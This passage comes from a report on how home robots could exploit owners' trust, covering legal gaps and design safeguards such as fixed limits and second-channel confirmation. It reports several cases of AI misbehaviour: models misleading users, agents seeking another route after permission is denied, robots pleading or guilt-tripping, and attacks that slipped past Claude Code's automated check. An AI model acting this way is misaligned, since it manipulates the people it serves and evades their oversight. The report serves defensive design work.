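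Some real cases involve workers. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that contractors labelling images to train iRobot's software had posted pictures taken by test versions of its Roomba in private social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet. The people in the pictures had agreed to data collection, but not to having the pictures shared on social media. In 2023, the FTC alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as their bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

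In both cases, people looked at what they should not have seen, but nobody spoke through the device to get something from the person at home. A remote operator of a home robot could do both, though in NEO's case supposedly only during a session the owner has booked.

The law treats workers and relatives differently. Under European data protection law, a company must control what personal data its staff can see and is responsible if they misuse it. That law does not apply to purely personal or household activity, which covers much of what a relative does with a family robot. The AI Act also puts no duties on people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes, though a court might well decide that stealing from a relative is not a personal purpose. Security rules offer little protection against a relative who has permission to use the robot, because they are meant to keep out people who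 don't.

That leaves ordinary criminal law, such as the offence of fraud by abuse of position in England and Wales, which covers people who are supposed to safeguard someone's financial interests and dishonestly exploit that position. It would fit a carer or relative who manages an old person's money, whether or not they used a robot. It would be hard to prove who was controlling the robot when it made the request.

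### The AI model

The model that chooses the robot's words could also mislead the owner even if nobody intends to harm her. Losey and Sadigh showed in a simulation how a robot could come to mislead someone while pursuing an ordinary goal. There is no documented case of a home robot doing this to get money or access. Miko 3's pleas to stay are perhaps the closest example, because it isn't clear whether the company planned them or a language model generated them.

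Some AI developers have published rules for how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. A business that builds a product on Claude may restrict what Claude does in many ways, but may not turn it against the product's users, for example by having it create false urgency. According to the constitution, Claude may be manipulating someone if it would not be comfortable telling them how it is influencing them.

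OpenAI's Model Spec has similar rules. A model should not steer users towards its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts, and it should not pursue extra goals such as selling more of OpenAI's services. A home robot that followed either document could recommend a detergent but could not pretend that the price was about to go up.

These are the companies' own rules, and a robot's owner generally can't sue a developer for breaking them. A robot maker can also choose a model from a developer that has no such rules. Models don't always follow the rules either. The AI in Gressel and colleagues' texting experiment, which ran on older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, deceived people because the researchers had instructed it to. OpenAI had already published a version of its Model Spec by then, though Anthropic's constitution came later.

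A short test is also a poor guide to how a robot will behave over long use. When U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested seven chatbot toys in 2026, the safety filters of two became less reliable as conversations continued, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One of them, a $120 stuffed panda, gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives. These failures were unrelated to earning trust, but a home robot may talk with its users for years, and no tester will observe all of those conversations.

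### Voluntary standards

Two voluntary standards deal with influence more directly than most of the laws do. One is BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023. It asks designers to identify ethical hazards, judge the risk and reduce it, as they do with physical hazards. Its hazards include deception, unnecessary human likeness and addiction to robots. A designer who followed it would have to think about Miko 3's sad face before the robot went on sale. But a company can ignore the guide without penalty unless a customer or regulator insists on it.

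IEEE 7008, from the engineers' association IEEE, covers nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. Its scope defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than Article 5 because it includes influence that is open and does no serious harm. It could cover a robot that mentions how much work it has done just before it asks for something. IEEE 7008 aims to give designers a method for using such nudges ethically, so it leaves them much room to decide which are acceptable.

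Another common remedy is to tell people what they are dealing with and let them decide. *Knowledge Isn't Power* argues that this may not work for social robots. If people respond to a friendly machine by instinct, they may keep doing so after reading an accurate description of it, just as filmgoers cry over characters they know are invented. Robots can also restrict people's choices physically. If a robot can hand over an object but can't take it back, the person is left holding it, whatever she has consented to. The argument is plausible, but it rests largely on studies of how strongly people react to robots, and few of those studies tested whether a good warning would have changed what people did.

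### When a robot simply asks

Suppose the laundry robot has worked for six weeks without lying or making its work look better than it was. It then asks, "Could you read me the code on your phone, please?" and gives no reason. If the request is part of a theft, it is hard to say which rules for robots it breaks.

Article 5 requires a manipulative, deceptive or subliminal technique, and neither folding laundry well nor asking politely for a code is one. If the robot had falsely said that a shop needed the code to confirm a detergent order, that would have been deceptive. A lawyer could argue that keeping quiet about the purpose is also deceptive, and consumer law forbids companies to leave out information that people need. But that rule covers decisions about buying, paying or using contractual rights, and reading out a code may not be one. The owner would also have to show that the robot had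 appreciably impaired her judgement, but the evidence from Hertfordshire suggests that many people would have agreed to its requests anyway.

The AI developers' rules would be more useful if the model were told what the code was for, since it should then refuse to ask for it. But an intruder doesn't have to reveal that. The security rules might have kept the intruder out, but they don't limit what a robot may ask for after a break-in, or when the person misusing it already had access.

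If a person then empties the account, the law on theft and fraud applies. The owner's bank may still refuse to refund her if it can show that she was grossly negligent in giving out the code. The law is less clear if the model asked for the code and misused it without anyone intending that, because theft and fraud generally require a dishonest person. She could try to sue the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require her to prove the company was at fault. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so she could claim for a laptop the robot had dropped but not for the money missing from her account.

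## Design safeguards for home robots

Few of the rules for home robots cover a robot that politely asks for a security code, so an owner's protection depends largely on how the maker designs the robot. Suppose the laundry robot has worked for three months without a mistake. In one week it asks its owner to pour orange juice on a plant, read out a code her bank has just sent, and unlock the front door for a courier. A good design should make the first request easy to refuse and stop the second from succeeding. The third is harder to design for, because most couriers are honest and she wants her parcels.

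Most of the robot experiments described so far demonstrate overtrust but do not test remedies. *Overtrusting robots*, which Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues wrote after a 2020 workshop, is a research agenda that mostly poses questions. It covers six topics: the definition of overtrust, deception, human-likeness, the companies and services around a robot, liability, and education. Some of the most useful recent trials concern AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, for example by sending emails or running code. These agents already ask their users for permission many times a day.

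### Warnings and first-hand experience

The simplest safeguard is to tell owners what the robot cannot do. The cat-feeding study gives little reason to rely on this, since neither bad reviews nor a botched demonstration significantly changed how often people checked. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a more explicit disclosure on 418 adults in the UK, who rated an AI's assessments of photographs of skin lesions. One group saw no examples of the AI's output beforehand. Three others saw examples where the AI was confident, examples where it was unconfident, or one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer a great deal.

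This last group rated individual assessments differently from the people who had seen no examples, but the difference was small and appeared on only some measures. The cases people saw explained slightly more of the variation in their trust (6.4%) than the introduction did (5.4%). Trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising, as nobody told participants which assessments were right. The study measured only ratings, so it cannot show whether a warning would stop anyone from following bad advice.

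Ullrich and colleagues suggest letting people experience failure instead. If a coffee machine overfilled the cup about every third time, its owner would learn to watch it. They admit that planned failures would annoy customers and damage the maker's reputation, and they think subtler signs of imperfection, such as faulty grammar, are more realistic. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes structured first sessions in which people encounter a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. The sessions would probably need repeating, because the cat robot's bad demonstration lost most of its effect on trust within a week.

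All these lessons are about competence, so an owner who has seen her robot drop socks may watch the socks more closely, but she has learned nothing about who might be controlling it. A short rule such as "this robot never needs a code from your phone" is a more promising way to protect her bank code than a list of the robot's weaknesses, because she can apply it without judging how reliable the robot is. The company would have to follow the rule too, even when she connects the robot to a new app.

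### Checks that take seconds

People check less as their trust grows, and this is partly reasonable. A check is worth making if it costs less than the chance that something has gone wrong multiplied by the loss the check would prevent. Suppose a bad wash would ruin $50 worth of clothes. If the owner expects this once in 100 washes, checking the settings is worth up to 50 cents, or 90 seconds if she values her time at $20 an hour. If, after three good months, she expects it once in 1,000 washes, the check is worth only nine seconds. She may still glance at a display that shows the temperature, but she will stop opening an app and searching through its menus.

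Ullrich and colleagues did not vary how easy it was to check on the cat, so we cannot tell from their study how many more people would have checked if it had been easier. Some indirect evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step. Users may pay more attention to a plan because it is one readable document, but they also reject plans simply because they want the work done differently.

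A home robot could provide a short summary each evening of what it had bought, whom it had let in and what it had asked for. This would help against a thief who occasionally overcharges by a euro. The entries about money and doors would have to come from the bank and the lock, since someone who had taken control of the robot could make it leave things out. The summary would put some privacy at risk, because a record of everyone who comes to the house would be valuable to thieves.

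### Sorting requests and confirming the serious ones

Owners can't check everything, so the robot's software should sort requests by what could go wrong. It should consider whether the owner could undo the effects, whether the request involves money or private information, and whether it would give anyone access to the owner's home or accounts. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social behaviour in everyday situations, applies similar distinctions. Under its rules, when an instruction is ambiguous, a robot may make one low-risk attempt that it can reverse. It must ask before it throws something away, changes a device's settings or touches anything private. It may still let in a friend whom the residents are expecting.

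Those rules govern what the robot does, but a dishonest robot can get the owner to act for it. The sorting must therefore also cover what the robot asks people to do. If a robot may not open the door to a stranger by itself, the same precautions should apply when it asks its owner to open it.

Software makes mistakes when it sorts actions by their consequences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label the functions available to AI agents by consequence, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where users had forbidden a whole category, the system allowed 14% of the functions it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut wrongly allowed functions to 11% but raised wrongly blocked ones to 7%. Yan tested only honest descriptions. An attacker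 would try to make a request look harmless, and some requests, such as "read me the number on your screen", already look that way.

The owner should confirm serious requests through a second channel that the robot does not control. If the robot wants to pay for something, for example, her bank's app could show her the amount and the recipient and wait for her to press a button. The six-digit code that a bank sends to her phone is also meant to be a second channel, because a thief who has her password probably does not have her phone. She loses that protection if she reads the code out to the robot, and a robot with cameras may not even need to ask if the phone lights up on the kitchen counter. Pressing a button is safer because there is no code for the robot to hear or see.

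The confirmation message also has to state what the user is approving. Prompts that only ask "Allow this action?" leave users "essentially guessing", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Confirming through a second channel takes time and excludes people who have no smartphone or cannot read its screen. A relative could confirm for them, but the relative may be the person misusing the robot.

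### When confirming becomes a habit

People may stop reading confirmation prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check. Even so, the refusal rate was low enough to make a confirmation prompt a poor last safeguard.

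Smaller studies had similar results. Of the 16 users of AI agents in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the software was approving actions automatically. Some people had turned off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

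An owner who confirms two deliveries a week would take about six months to reach 50 confirmations. Prompts spread over months may dull her attention less than 50 in one sitting, but the sessions in Anthropic's study could not show this.

Yan's main experiment gives reason to doubt that asking less often is the right remedy. In it, 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

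| How people gave permission | Prompts per person | Improper actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| Approved only what an AI reviewer passed on to them | 10 | 54% |
| Set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant then asked, they still approved two thirds of the improper actions (133 of 199). Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison was not fully random, and no real money or messages were at stake.

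The "never" rules blocked all 31 improper actions they covered. The people who set them did not have to stay alert, because they had already decided.

### Limits that a good record never loosens

As with those rules, the owner or maker sets a fixed limit before anyone makes a request, and the robot's good service doesn't change it. Claude Code has a similar limit on sending secrets or code to outsiders. Its automated check should never approve such an action, so a user who wants it has to leave the mode that uses the check or run the command herself. A home robot could treat bank codes the same way and never ask for or accept one. An owner who needs to use a code would type it in herself, away from the robot's cameras.

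Without such limits, people tend to give an agent more permission as they use it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. Some of this is sensible, because they have learned what the agent does well. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of trust. If a home robot stopped asking for permission after 50 approvals, it could be mistaking its owner's tiredness for consent.

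Lasting permission can be safe if it is narrow. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a boundary, such as emails to one company's addresses. People chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary system, but each approval permitted less, because the ordinary version covered everything the tool could do. An owner might similarly let the robot admit couriers from one shop on weekday afternoons, but only as far as the hall.

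A cap on what one request can obtain works even if the user is deceived. In the earlier waiting example, a €50 cap reduced the loss even when it did not remove the thief's reason to wait. The robot also needs a monthly limit, because €50 a day comes to €1,500 in a month. Requests for bank codes need a ban, because the loss depends on what the code opens, and a cap on the robot's spending cannot limit that.

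The bank should enforce the robot's spending limit, and the lock's own settings should control who can enter and when. Azdoufal could remotely change what an Eiliko companion robot said, and an intruder with that much control might also change a spending limit stored in the robot. This arrangement is less convenient for the owner, who will sometimes have to make a large purchase or let in a plumber herself, however well the robot has behaved.

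### Who is asking, and why

When a robot makes a request, its owner should be able to see whether the request comes from the robot's own software, a relative's account or an employee operating the robot remotely. A small display naming the source would be more informative than NEO's glowing ring, provided the software that chooses the robot's words could not alter the display. This would help against a relative using his own account, but less against someone who had stolen the owner's.

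In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), participants also wanted robotic furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, and to state what it was about to do and why. The study did not test whether explanations led to better decisions. An explanation can also be false, like the one given to the Harvard students who opened the door for a robot from an invented delivery company.

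A robot that runs on a language model can produce endless explanations of this kind. Mazzola and colleagues warn that these can be convincing yet misrepresent how the robot reached its decision, and that long ones interrupt what people are doing. A useful explanation is short and contains something the owner can check elsewhere. For example, "A courier from the shop is here with order 4471" is useful if she can find the order on the shop's own website, whereas "I need the code to finish setting up" gives her nothing to check.

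### Taking no for an answer

A later experiment by Pasquali suggests that a robot can reverse many refusals by arguing. Players of an interactive story accepted or refused manipulative offers. A Furhat robot, a talking head, then argued for whichever option they had not chosen, and they decided again. The 19 people who played remotely reversed 64.5% of their acceptances and 47.4% of their refusals. By these figures, compliance rose overall from 32% to about 44%, because players had refused most of the offers at first.

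The experiment was small and unfinished, and it had no comparison group that reconsidered without hearing the robot's arguments, so some people may have changed their minds without them. But if a robot has anything like this influence, it should accept the first refusal of any request that isn't for the owner's benefit. The same influence could also make the robot useful for warning people about scams, as Pasquali hopes, as long as whoever controls it is honest.

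The ban has to cover the purpose of a request as well as its wording. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that looked for another way to proceed after a user denied permission. If an owner refuses to read out a code, the robot should not then ask her to show it her phone screen.

The robot should also not mention past favours or look disappointed. Reminding its owner that it has done three months of laundry could make them feel indebted, as help in the trivia game apparently did. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) describes cleaning robots that tried to get people to move out of the way. One called itself "just a poor cleaner who has to do its job", and another said it would like to party with the person afterwards. *Knowledge Isn't Power* cites a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script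 tailored to their culture, and another that drew out intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. Banning such tactics would inconvenience owners little, because a robot that is really stuck could still ask somebody to move a chair.

### Less human-like robots

A broader measure is to make robots less human-like, with plainer faces and fewer signs of emotion. The robot dog study supports some restraint, since attentive behaviour made people feel they could count on a dog that had searched badly. But Aroyo and colleagues call general advice to avoid human-likeness "too simplistic". People may trust a robot too much because they think it means well, or because they think machines do not make mistakes. A human-like manner may strengthen the belief that the robot means well, but it may also remind people that the robot is fallible. They add that a robot with eyes could use its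 gaze to direct people's attention to things like exit signs, which few participants noticed in the smoke-filled corridor at Georgia Tech.

That argument is theoretical, and the Drexel experiment complicates it, because Pepper's expressive manner did not protect its influence when it made mistakes. Restraint also has a drawback for people who want company. Gul and colleagues cite studies in which companion robots reduced stress and depression in older people, and a robot that never seemed pleased to see anyone might not have that effect. Ullrich and colleagues' signs of imperfection have a drawback too, because, as the researchers point out, small quirks can make a product more likeable.

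As a compromise, the robot could be as lively in conversation as its owner likes but change to a flat voice and a blank face for any request involving money, access or private information. The owner would then notice when the subject had become serious. An intruder could skip this change, so it would protect the owner mainly from the company and its AI model.

### Testing after trust has formed

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* argues that the most important case is someone who trusts a robot too much after many routine uses. This person is at the greatest risk, but single-session studies of first-time users cannot capture trust that builds over repeated use.

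A test before sale could therefore work like the household experiment proposed earlier. The robot would make improper requests only after weeks of ordinary work, and these would do no real harm. Testers playing an intruder, a relative and a remote employee should each write some of the requests, because a robot under honest control might never make them. The maker would record how many people complied and, more importantly, whether the bank, the lock or the fixed limits would have prevented the loss. Even if none of 60 households would have lost anything, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 5%.

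The attacks should also be new to the maker. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Claude Code's automated check, it shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the check stopped about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Testing with the shared attacks alone could not have shown whether the check had improved in general or only against those attacks.

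Long trials with households are expensive, and a software update can make their results out of date. Makers could save these trials for new models and major changes. After every update, they could repeat the attacks on the robot's fixed limits, which don't require households to take part.

### Three requests after three good months

The table applies each safeguard to the three requests.

| Safeguard | Pour juice on a plant | Read out a bank code | Unlock the door for a courier |
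|---|---|---|---|
| Stating limits | The manual warns of odd mistakes, but she may have forgotten | She remembers that the robot never needs codes | She knows the robot cannot recognise a false courier |
| Cheap check | She looks up whether juice harms plants | She reads what the bank's message says the code is for | She looks at the door camera and the order |
| Sorting and second channel | Hard to undo but cheap, so one spoken question is enough | The software classes it as forbidden, so there is nothing to confirm | The lock's app shows the shop and order, and she presses a button |
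| Fixed limits | None needed | Neither asked for nor accepted, whatever the record | Hall only, one opening, at agreed hours |
| Who and why | "To water it" sounds wrong at once | A display may reveal a remote user | She can check the order number with the shop |
| No pressure | Her refusal ends the matter | No mention of three months' laundry | No plea that the courier is getting wet |
| Restrained expression | Makes little difference | Flat voice signals a serious request | Flat voice signals a serious request |
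| Testing before sale | Shows how many owners obey | Shows whether any wording gets past the ban | Shows how often a false courier gets in |

A robot's request to pour juice on a plant hardly needs a special safeguard, because the owner would lose only the plant. If the robot made her confirm every such minor request on her phone, it would use up attention she needs for requests involving the door.

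Most of the entries in the code column are backups to the fixed limit. If an intruder disables that limit and the robot asks for the code anyway, her best remaining defence is to remember the rule. It is the only defence in that column that neither depends on the robot nor requires her to stop and check something.

Couriers are the hardest case. Banning the robot from letting them in would be safe but would defeat much of the point of having a robot at home all day. The owner may come to approve requests out of habit, so protection has to come mainly from limits on where and when the robot can admit someone. If she approves a false courier without looking, that person gets into the hall once, on a weekday afternoon, and a locked inner door protects the rest of the house.

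### The cost of too little trust

Safeguards can also leave people with too little trust in a robot. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) distinguishes misuse, which comes from too much trust, from disuse, which comes from too little. Ullrich and colleagues mention paper mill operators in the 1980s who did not want to trust automated controllers and so did not benefit from them. Gul and colleagues note that people are unlikely to use a robot they consider untrustworthy. They also cite a finding that patients who trusted their healthcare providers more were more likely to take their medicines, though that finding was about trust in people, not robots.

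Suppose a robot reminds an elderly man to take his tablets twice a day, or 730 times a year, and once every ten years makes a dishonest request as part of an attempt to steal from him. If a general warning makes him 10 percentage points less likely to do anything the robot asks, he will miss 73 more doses a year, and the warning will prevent one theft every hundred years. These numbers are invented, but reminders are so much more common than thefts that general distrust would do more harm than good even if the true figures were very different.

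Narrow safeguards mostly avoid this problem, because banning requests for bank codes gives him no reason to ignore his tablets. The rule against repeated asking needs an exception for reminders, since a reminder that stops after one "not now" is of little use. Participants in the robotic furniture study welcomed unrequested help with routine tasks such as medication, but preferred the robot to wait for a request in other situations.

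If a home robot is allowed to repeat medication reminders, an intruder could exploit that permission by telling a patient to take four tablets instead of two. The patient and his pharmacist should therefore agree on a schedule for repeat reminders that the robot cannot change. The robot could remind him about the evening dose as often as the schedule allows, but instructions for a new dose would have to come directly from the pharmacist, and he could check them against the printed label on the box in a few seconds.
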